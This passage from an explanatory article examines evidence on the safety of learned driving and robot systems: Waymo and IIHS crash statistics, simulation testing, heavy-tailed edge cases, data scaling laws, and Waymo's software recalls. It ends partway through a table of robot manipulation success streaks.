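If the assessor has a one per cent doubt that the new version is as safe as the old one, the new version needs 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs more miles than the old version did from scratch, because the assessor had strong direct evidence for the old version but has only an 80% belief that the new one is as safe. If engineers repeated all the checks behind the original 90% confidence on the new version, they could start again and would need only 69 million miles. The same calculation applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city, except that the assessor's confidence is then that the new streets are no harder, rather than that the new software is as safe.

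Most updates probably make a car safer, but Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad fix can do, so a long safe record before a fix doesn't show that the car is safe after it. Extending the trend in past failures doesn't show this either. Zhao and colleagues fitted several reliability models to 51 months of Waymo's reports on disengagements, the moments when a test driver takes over from the car. The models predicted that the next disengagement would come after 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Predictions like this can be useful for planning tests, but if the latest update had made the car much worse, they wouldn't reflect the change until the next failure.

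Showing that a new version is no worse than the old one is harder for a deep network than for ordinary software. A programmer who changes ten lines can often show which parts of the program the change affects, but retraining a network can change its behaviour in any situation, including some that the old version handled well.

### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock called for in their 2016 RAND report, which looked unattainable at the time. The latest release on the company's online safety data hub, still current in late November 2026, covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

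Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

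The 95% figure corresponds to about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. That difference is too large to be explained by chance. But with so few crashes, a couple more would noticeably change the percentage, so the injury figure, which is based on around 180 crashes, is more stable.

The improvement is uneven. Injury crashes with another vehicle at intersections were down by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes were down by only 48% and made up nearly half of all remaining injury crashes.

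Waymo's staff build the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where the cars operate, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, since crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city. They also raise the human injury rate, because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the 82% would drop to about 74%. They don't make it for serious injuries or for crashes that set off airbags, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfair to Waymo.

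They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Usually only one of the cars in a collision belongs to the company's fleet, so comparing the fleet's crashes per mile with that of human drivers would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

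### The insurers' study

Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did one in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. They used the crash reports that companies must send to the US road safety regulator, from July 2021 to the end of 2024. In that time, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Human drivers in the same areas drove about 222 billion miles, again excluding freeways.

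The main difficulty for Teoh and colleagues was that companies had to report even the smallest bumps, while people often don't report much worse crashes. For injuries, Waymo adjusts for this by raising the figure for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues instead lowered the figure for driverless cars. They read the description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a famous company's name. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They narrowed 1,692 reports about several companies to 736 real crashes on public roads with the automation in use, and judged that 159 of these were, or might be, worth reporting. Of those 159, 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver.

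That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction is 60% to 75%. There were 81% fewer injury crashes.

The 81% is close to Waymo's own 82%, but the two figures are based on different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS benchmark is 1.49. In San Francisco the gap is wider, at 6.71 against 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area. The percentages are still close because IIHS also counted fewer of Waymo's crashes.

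The agreement between two such different methods on a large reduction is reassuring. But they aren't fully independent, because both depend on Waymo's own mileage and its reports to the regulator. They also agree less well in individual cities. IIHS found only 35% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on so few miles that it is almost meaningless.

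Some of the other breakdowns rest on just as little data. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes between driverless Waymo cars and cyclists, which gives a rate 19% above the human rate, with a confidence interval from 62% below the human rate to more than three times it. Waymo's newer data cover more than five times the mileage and include nine injury crashes with cyclists, while the benchmark predicts 65.

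### Objections to the comparison

Critics of these comparisons have several points, and the researchers concede most of them.

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Among the empty cars, 81% of the crashes caused damage but no injuries, compared with 55% among the occupied ones, so empty cars account for part of the lower injury rate. They can't account for the 68% drop in crashes of all severities, or for the drop in airbag deployments, since Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. It's also fair to count an empty car as a benefit, at least if the cars don't add much traffic by driving around without passengers.

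Both comparisons also use average drivers as the benchmark, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues say that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe", and that it is also legitimate to ask how a car compares with the best a person could do. They defend the average as quick and easy to use. A benchmark of sober drivers would require their mileage, which Waymo says is hard to estimate. Human drivers also use older cars on average. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared its cars with human-driven models from 2018 to 2021. The reduction in injury claims was 90% relative to these newer models and 92% relative to all human-driven cars, so vehicle age explains very little of it.

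Driving conditions were also fairly easy. None of the cities gets much snow, and almost half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody knows how much of each group's driving was on such streets, so this may or may not bias the result. Either way, we can't infer much from the figures about safety on freeways or in harsh winters.

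Waymo's results don't show how safe other companies' driverless cars are, and no other company publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the results evidence of greater safety "on a limited scale", but says the reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, and some were entirely blacked out.

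Waymo also pools miles from all its software releases. Analyzing each release separately would leave too few crashes to estimate its crash rate. The pooled data give a good estimate of how the service has performed, but a weaker one of how the current version will perform. Waymo uses a separate internal process to decide whether to release a new version.

### Has Waymo cut deaths?

Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them only together with serious injuries. The distance needed depends on the human death rate used for comparison. By the rule of three, even with no deaths, Waymo would need 275 million miles to show that its rate is below the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly more than the 271.3 million it has driven. The requirement rises to about 294 million miles if the comparison is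 NHTSA's estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

In the IIHS data, human drivers in the four cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national figure partly because it counts a crash between two cars twice. At that rate, average drivers would be in about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, and would have about a one-in-three chance of being in none. The absence of deaths in the IIHS sample is therefore almost no evidence of a lower fatal crash rate.

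Over 271.3 million miles, the same human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars had been in none or one, the improvement would be statistically significant, while two would fall just short. The true number can't be much larger than two, since Waymo counts only about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, though it leaves out cases for which it couldn't get a police report. This calculation is rough because Waymo's cars and the human drivers used a different mix of streets. But it suggests that perhaps another year or two of driving would show whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes, which in 2016 looked like it would take centuries.

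### Finding rare failures in simulation

A company can test far more miles in a simulator than its fleet could ever drive. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, when it had driven about 20 million on roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. But simulating only ordinary traffic is inefficient. If the car fails once in a million runs, it takes about 100 million runs to measure the failure rate to within roughly 10%, and nearly all of them end without a failure.

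Importance sampling is a way to get the same answer from fewer runs. Testers make dangerous situations far more common in the simulator than on the road, and then give each failure less weight to make up for it. Suppose p(x) is how often situation x arises in reality, q(x) is how often the testers simulate it, and f(x) is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. After n runs, the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1 / n) × sum over runs of f(x) × p(x) / q(x)

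Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car once in 100,000 trips down a street, and the car fails to stop one time in ten, so it hits a child once in a million trips. The testers put a running child in half of their simulated trips, and each run with a child gets a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. In 1,000 runs, about 500 include a child and about 50 of those end in failure. The estimate is then 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in a million, which matches the true rate. The typical error is about 14%. Matching that accuracy with ordinary simulated trips would take about 50 million runs.

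It is hard to know which situations to make more common. In the example, somebody had already thought of the child. Suppose the car also fails once in a million ordinary trips for a different reason, perhaps a reflection in a shop window. The failure will almost certainly not occur in the 500 ordinary runs, so the testers will report half the true failure rate, with a small margin of error that makes the estimate look reliable.

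Computers can do some of the searching. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make risky moves, such as cutting in, when these were most likely to expose a weakness. Such training normally fails because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the program nothing to learn from, so they removed those moments from the training data and joined up the dangerous ones. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and could estimate its crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. They weighted the results to correct for the extra risky moves, but the estimate is unbiased only for traffic that matches their model of how people drive.

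A simulator can also test a driverless car in crashes that really happened. Waymo reports that it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths that doesn't require hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but it covers only crashes that people have had and leaves out any new kinds that a driverless car might cause.

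All these methods depend on a realistic simulator and on knowing how common each situation is. If children actually run out once in 20,000 trips, the estimate in the example is five times too low. If the simulated child is easier for the cameras to see than a real one in a dark coat, the estimate will also be too low, and running more simulations won't correct it. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made huge simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment itself could be trusted.

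Newer work on robot arms tries to measure that doubt. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy many times in simulation and a few times on a real robot, with each real run matched to a simulated one from the same starting position. The average difference within the pairs shows how far off the simulator is, and they use it to correct the large set of simulated results:

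success rate ≈ average of all simulated runs + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

This cut the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25%, a modest reduction that applies to average success rates. For rare failures, the rule of three again limits what the pairs can show. If the simulator and the real robot agree in all 299 of 299 pairs, they could still disagree in 1% of cases. The real robot could therefore have a failure rate of 1 in 100 even if the simulated rate were one in a million.

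## Why learned systems keep failing in rare situations

Testers can simulate a running child because they have thought of that case, but driverless cars on real streets also meet situations nobody anticipated. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes some examples. A driverless taxi following a long articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the back half and ran into it. Another drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Koopman and Widen accept that human drivers make all these kinds of mistake too.

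Engineers can try to repair each fault once they know about it. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that repairing faults one by one may still never make a car safe enough. His argument starts with the roads and would apply even if engineers repaired every known fault perfectly.

### A few common surprises or many rare ones

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, compares two imaginary cars. Both meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, so they have the same safety record. One has 100 kinds of surprise in store for it and the other has 100,000. Each company then drives a billion miles and repairs everything that goes wrong:

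| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| How often any surprise occurs | Once in 1 million miles | Once in 1 million miles |
| Kinds met in 1 billion test miles | All of them, about ten times each | About 1,000, or 1% |
| Surprises after perfect repairs | Almost none | One in 1.01 million miles |

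The company with 100,000 kinds has done a thousand repairs and improved its car by 1%. More driving helps only slowly, because if every kind is equally common,

share of kinds not yet met = e^(−miles driven / miles between occurrences of one kind)

By this formula, the company needs about 69 billion miles to halve the rate of surprises and 230 billion to cut it by 90%. In its 271 million driverless miles, Waymo would have encountered about 270 of the 100,000 kinds.

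Koopman's example is purely heavy-tailed, but its numbers are hypothetical, and the slide that describes the real world as heavy-tailed has a question mark in its title. Real roads probably have both common and rare surprises. Testing removes the common ones first, so progress slows, as Littlewood and Strigini found with conventional software.

A rare event can also be missing from the training data without any distribution shift. In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares this to learning about a lottery from a million tickets. The sample is fair, but it probably doesn't include the grand prize, which is what people care about most. Likewise, severe crashes are rare per mile but account for much of the harm.

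### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A company can estimate which of Koopman's two cars its own resembles. The method comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If engineers keep a log of surprises and sort them into kinds, then

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of surprises in the log and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. To see why, take one entry out of the log at random and pretend that it is the next surprise. It is new only if no other entry is of the same kind, and that is true of f₁ of the n entries.

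After a billion miles, each of Koopman's cars has logged about 1,000 surprises. For the car with 100 kinds of surprise, nearly every kind appears several times, so the estimate is close to zero. For the car with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99%.

The estimate is fairly accurate on average, even for modest samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) cites a proof that its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. The estimate assumes that the surprises are independent and that the world and the car stay the same, so it is less reliable in a new city or after a major software update.

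Deciding what counts as a kind of situation is a more awkward problem. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) apply the same idea to machine learning by estimating how much of a system's use falls in kinds of situation with too few examples. One of their datasets has 1,533 five-second recordings from two people wearing motion sensors. Sorted by activity, such as walking or climbing stairs, the recordings fall into 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor makes 44, and adding the intensity of the movement makes 78. When data like these are sorted even more finely, they estimate that about 95% of use falls in kinds with fewer than five examples.

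They get 95% again for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and present the match as a sign that the problem is general. This is weak evidence, because 275 admissions spread over many codes will leave most codes with only a few patients. But their work does show how much the result depends on how cases are sorted. If a school bus at dusk counts as a different kind of situation from a school bus at noon, a company's log will contain far more kinds that appear only once. Ideally, engineers would group situations that the car handles in the same way, but they can't be sure in advance which those are.

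Pal and colleagues also split a system's accuracy into two parts. If B is the share of use in thinly covered situations, then

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-covered situations + B × accuracy in thinly covered ones

Suppose 2% of the situations a robot meets are poorly represented in its training data. If it is right 60% of the time in those situations and 99.9% of the time in the rest, its overall accuracy is 99.1%, but the 2% accounts for almost nine-tenths of its failures. Eliminating every failure in the other 98% would raise its accuracy only to 99.2%.

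### Ordinary things in new combinations

A situation can surprise a learned system even when everything in it is familiar. Koopman's 2026 essay gives an example with a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which appear in any decent set of driving data. If the sign is on a fixed pole and someone is resting a hand on the pole, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow", even though the two scenes can look nearly the same in a camera image.

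The number of combinations grows very fast. With 30 ordinary features, such as rain, a cyclist or a parked van, there are 4,060 ways to choose three and 142,506 ways to choose five, which is already more than Koopman's 100,000 kinds.

Most of these combinations will cause no trouble. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, give the example of an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian. The rarity of this combination doesn't matter if the car copes with it without special work by its engineers. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) also notes that not every rare case is difficult, even if it never came up in development. The length of the tail therefore depends partly on what the system has learned. A system that has learned the right general rule can handle thousands of combinations easily. One with a poor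 rule can fail on something that people find unremarkable, such as light haze, which Koopman, Kane and Black mention as a possible trigger.

A single wrong assumption can make a system fail in a rare situation. The post *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), on Koopman's blog, describes a test car that encountered kangaroos in Australia. Its software estimated an animal's distance by assuming that the animal's feet were on the ground, which does not work for an animal in mid-hop. A billion simulated miles without kangaroos would not have revealed the problem.

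### Why training makes poor use of rare examples

Even if the training data includes a rare event, that event contributes little to the average loss. Liu and Feng (2022) add in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the little information the event provides tends to get lost in noise.

At each step of training, a program takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the network's numbers. If a batch has 1,000 examples and a rare event occurs in one example in a million, about 999 out of 1,000 batches don't contain the event. Those batches still change the network's numbers, based entirely on other examples.

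Liu and Feng work out how bad this can get. They assume that ordinary examples contribute nothing useful to the gradient on average, but that each one adds as much random variation as a rare example does. If rare examples make up a share ρ of the data, then

variance of the gradient using all examples ≥ (1 / ρ) × variance using only the rare ones

When an event occurs in one example out of a million, the variance is at least a million times larger. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so an equally clear signal would require about a million times as much data.

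The assumption fits the start of training, when the network is bad at everything. Once the network handles ordinary driving well, ordinary examples should produce smaller adjustments and less noise, so the real penalty is probably well below a million. But the formula still explains why adding more ordinary driving is an inefficient way to teach a car about emergencies.

Training only on crashes wouldn't solve the problem either. Liu and Feng point out that the program also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing, since it learns from the difference between the two. A recording of a crash may also contain long stretches before anything dangerous happens, so Feng and colleagues later removed the uneventful moments from their training data.

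### What another nine costs

More data does reduce a network's errors, and researchers can measure how fast. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that error on new examples falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data:

error ≈ a × m^(−β)

Here m is the number of training examples, a is a constant for the problem, and β sets how steeply the error falls. Earlier theory mostly predicted a β of 0.5 or 1, but the experiments showed that researchers have to measure it for each type of problem. Better network designs reduced a but did not change β. A better design therefore reduces the data needed for a given error rate by a fixed factor, but each further tenfold cut in errors, such as going from 99% to 99.9% success, still requires multiplying the data by as much as before.

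By this formula, one further nine takes 10^(1/β) times as much data:

| β | Data for one further nine | Data for two further nines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as much | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.3 | About 2,150 times | About 4.6 million times |

Suppose a company reaches a 99% success rate on a driving task with a million miles of data. With a β of 0.5, it needs 100 million miles to reach 99.9% and 10 billion to reach 99.99%. With a β of 0.3, it needs 4.6 trillion miles to reach 99.99%, which is more than all Americans drive in a year.

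Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels unusual driving data, told Tech Brew (2026) that many executives would be content with 99.9%, but that carmakers have learned they need about 99.997%. He gave no unit, so the figures could be per image, per manoeuvre or per trip. Whatever the unit, going from 99.9% to 99.997% means a 33-fold cut in failures, which would take about 1,100 times as much data if β is 0.5.

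All this seems to contradict Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work. In the October 2025 interview with Patel, he also recalled a Waymo demonstration drive from around 2014 that was basically perfect. He thought then that the technology was very close.

The two accounts are consistent if a company's supply of data grows fast enough. If its useful data grows tenfold every year, it gains a nine every two years with a β of 0.5, and every three years and four months with a β of 0.3. Karpathy's guess of two or three nines in five years at Tesla is about one every two years. The match may be a coincidence, because he was guessing and engineers also improve a car with better sensors, maps and hand-written rules. If the supply of data stops growing, nines should come more and more slowly according to the learning curve, but not according to Karpathy's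 rule.

Driving systems do follow such curves. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo models on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers. The models' error in predicting how road users would move fell as a power of the computing used in training. Their driving also improved in a simulator that responded to their actions. For the same amount of computing, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model, which leaves more of the computing for training on extra data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models may need this data to capture less common kinds of driving.

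Steady improvement in average performance can hide uneven progress in rare situations. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), simulated driving results mostly followed a power law in the amount of training data, but the results for reversing were erratic because it happened so seldom. No reversing collisions occurred once the training data exceeded 5,000 scenes, which is encouraging, but there were too few cases to rule out a fairly high failure rate.

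The variety of the training data matters at least as much as the amount. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) trained robot arms on tasks such as pouring water from a bottle into a mug, then tested them in places they hadn't been trained in. Scores rose roughly as a power of the number of training environments. Extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping, and half of the 120 collected in each one worked about as well as all of them. A hundred times as many recordings from the same few rooms would therefore improve scores much less than the learning curve suggests. A fleet that drives the same streets every day could reach the same limit.

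### Shortcuts and underspecification

A network can get every training example right for the wrong reason, which is known as shortcut learning. Suppose everyone who walks near a robot arm during training wears an orange vest. The network may learn to slow the arm when it detects orange rather than when it detects a person. It would then pass every test in which people wear vests, but the arm could hit a visitor in a grey jacket.

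Koopman says that his team found a real fault of this type in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently not included rain or construction zones, where people wear yellow. According to Koopman, a network with such gaps can learn to treat anything yellow as a road sign. The missing examples caused systematic errors in detecting construction workers, who work next to moving traffic.

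Underspecification is a related problem. The training data may fit several different rules equally well, and chance then decides which one the network learns. For the 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained 50 copies of one image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test photographs but differed much more on altered ones, such as pixelated images. Networks for detecting eye disease also scored alike on the standard test but differed more on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

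Those networks are small by current standards, so we can't infer much about the latest models from the size of the differences. The same reasoning still applies to a larger network whenever its training data fit two rules equally well. For robots, this means an average score can't show which of two equally accurate versions is safer in a rare situation. To find out, someone has to think of that situation and test it.

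### Three Waymo recalls

Waymo's recalls show how rare failures happen in a mature system. The company has to explain each recall to NHTSA, in filings that describe the faults in some detail.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | December 2025 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| What the cars did | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on too early | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | Entered closed lanes and drove at speed |
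| Cause | Software judged that the car was blocking the bus | No cause given beyond the behaviour itself | Software gave other hazards priority, or did not recognise the zone |
| Waymo's response | Software repair | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy to follow | Freeway restrictions, then a software repair |

The school bus fault began in August 2025, when Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users were about to do. Waymo had already designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, which had not caused the problem before the update. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car running the new software could stop for a school bus, wrongly classify itself as being in the way, and drive off while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo knows of 12 resulting traffic citations and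 no collisions. It found the cause in October, after noticing more of these events, and had repaired the whole fleet by 17 November.

This resembles underspecification, though it was not a controlled experiment like D'Amour's. Waymo considered both the old and new versions good enough to release, but they behaved differently in a situation that its pre-release checks evidently did not cover well enough.

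The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road in San Antonio during extreme weather. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, and slowed down but kept going. On the same day, Waymo restricted driving in places and weather with a high risk of flooding.

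Twelve of the 13 construction zone events happened on two days. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Koopman, Kane and Black warned in 2019 that weather, holidays and local events can make many cars meet the same unusual situation at once. A company that expects to learn from the first failure may have several more before it can react.

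It is unclear whether these are tail failures, because school buses and roadworks are common. Tech Brew makes this point about the buses, and Baniodeh and colleagues list construction zones and road closures among the situations in Waymo's research data. In some of the construction cases, the car failed to recognise something. But in the flood and school bus cases, it detected the hazard and then chose the wrong action. In the school bus cases, it had to balance two sensible aims, staying stopped and keeping out of the way, and got the balance wrong. This fits Koopman's point about combinations better than the popular idea that a car fails because it meets something it has never seen.

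Koopman says that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by a driverless car is by definition an edge case, because it must involve something the car had too little training on. This definition makes the claim impossible to disprove, so it is more useful to ask how many kinds of failure are left.

Waymo's recalls give a very rough idea of how often new kinds of failure appear. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) mentions two earlier recalls, one over towed vehicles and one over poles. With the three in the table and the two in November, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, that makes seven. Two involved closed freeway lanes and the other five each involved a different problem, so the Good-Turing estimate is a five in seven chance that the next recall will be about something new. The list is tiny and probably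 incomplete, and it depends on what Waymo and NHTSA decide to treat as a recall. Repairs may also not last, since cars were entering closed freeway lanes again within months of the June recall.

### The school buses in Austin

Waymo's software update of November 2025 did not end its school bus violations either. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News, including one on 12 January, well after the update and the recall. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when school buses were running.

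The district also tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, but this did not work, according to a March 2026 *Wired* story cited by Koopman. He takes this as evidence that training a system on a known problem may not fix it. He says the reason is still unclear, but he suspects end-to-end learning, in which one large network turns sensor data directly into driving. Such a network makes sophisticated behaviour easier to achieve, but it can be hard to work out which new examples would correct an unwanted behaviour.

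At least one of the later cases had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus on 12 January. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

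The 24 violations can't all count as failures of retraining. On 12 January, the car's software responded correctly at first, and a person overruled it. But the software was also uncertain about a bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, in clear daylight, two months after an update meant to improve its behaviour around school buses. The total doesn't show how much the software and the human backup each contributed to the violations.

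### How far engineers can shrink the tail

The best reply to Koopman is that developers can seek out or create rare examples instead of waiting for them. Suppose one kind of situation makes up 1 in 10,000 of a company's 10 million training examples, so there are 1,000 examples of it. With a β of 0.5, cutting errors in that situation tenfold takes 100,000 examples of it. The company would need a billion training examples in total to get that many through ordinary driving. If it stages, simulates or searches for the situation, it needs only 99,000 more examples, which enlarges the dataset by about 1%.

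This makes it practical to cut failures tenfold, for example by going from 99% to 99.9% success, in any kind of situation that engineers have identified. Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance technology to carmakers, argues for this approach and says that adding only more data and computing power brings diminishing returns on rare cases. The company is promoting its own tools for finding and training on important failures, so its view isn't neutral, but that view is consistent with the learning curves.

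Large fleets also encounter rare situations sooner. An American who drives the average of about 31 miles a day for 60 years covers about 680,000 miles. Waymo's cars have driven about 400 times as far, so they have probably encountered many situations that a typical driver sees once in a lifetime.

Engineers can also simulate variations of a failure they have seen. After a car fails to stop for a flooded road, they can vary the water's depth, the car's speed and the light. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's blog summary of the argument, recommends generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations. He thinks it may be impossible to reach acceptable safety with a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

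Simulation can also miss faults. If engineers repeat the same simulated tests and repair the software until it passes, they remove only the faults that those tests can find. Koopman, Kane and Black call this the pesticide paradox, a term from software testing, because the bugs that survive are the ones the tests can't detect. They add that simulation doesn't reduce the number of real miles needed to discover rare events, although ordinary cars with human drivers can do much of that driving.

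Larger pretrained models could reduce rare failures by adding knowledge from outside the robot's own data. A network trained on a vast range of images has had examples of people in yellow raincoats, even if the robot's own data contains none. In the robot arm experiments, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* got better results with DINOv2, an image network pretrained on a large scale, than with two alternatives. The resulting policies, trained on demonstrations that four people collected in one afternoon, succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. That is impressive generalisation from little data, but 90% is only one nine of reliability, and it can't be used to estimate the rate of failures that happen once in a million attempts.

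### Odd failures and a low crash rate

A heavy tail can make failures hard to eliminate without making them frequent. Both of Koopman's imaginary cars meet one unsafe surprise per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes over the same distance. Even if every surprise injured someone and the company never fixed a fault, surprises would cause only about a quarter as many injury crashes as the benchmark.

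Comparing death rates is a stricter test. The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles driven, so the same car would do worse than human drivers if more than one in 100 of its surprises led to a death.

A company can also measure the total harm from rare situations without knowing what those situations are. Waymo's large reduction in injury crashes already reflects the rare situations its cars met. This is the strongest evidence against the view that such situations make driverless cars unsafe, and it is compatible with every recall described here. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault, and the car in the flood was empty.

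The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the county around Austin had 15,872 crashes in 2024, and that the city recorded only two involving a self-driving car. Because there were so few self-driving cars, these counts are almost useless for comparing safety without the miles driven by each group.

A good record is also less reassuring when conditions change, because new streets or weather bring new rare situations. Two of Waymo's last four recalls concern freeway lanes, which its crash figures leave out. Koopman and Widen criticise the safety standard ISO 21448 because, although it allows for improvement after release, it presumes that developers will already have found and dealt with enough hazards to make the car acceptably safe. If hazards are heavy-tailed, substantial risks may remain at release, and the car needs a safe way to respond to situations its designers never considered.

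## How reliable robot manipulation is

Nobody has a record of robot manipulation (the handling of objects) comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles. Most published results come from a company's or laboratory's own trials, and each group chooses its own tasks and definition of success. A robot trained with machine learning can now succeed at least 99% of the time on simple tasks that engineers have prepared it for, but it succeeds far less often on harder tasks or in a home it has never been in.

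### The best results on real robots

In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced GEN-1, a model with an average success rate of 99%. The company's previous model averaged 64% on the same tasks, and a network trained on them from scratch averaged 19%. These averages match the separate figures the company gives for three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. For each task, GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data, on top of half a million hours of recordings from people wearing sensors.

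Generalist gives no number of trials for the 99%, but it does list long runs in which nobody had to intervene. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would sometimes manage most of them:

| Task | Successes in a row | Chance that a 99% robot would do this |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 42% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 37% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 13% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 13% |
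| Packing blocks | 1,800 | About 1 in 70 million |

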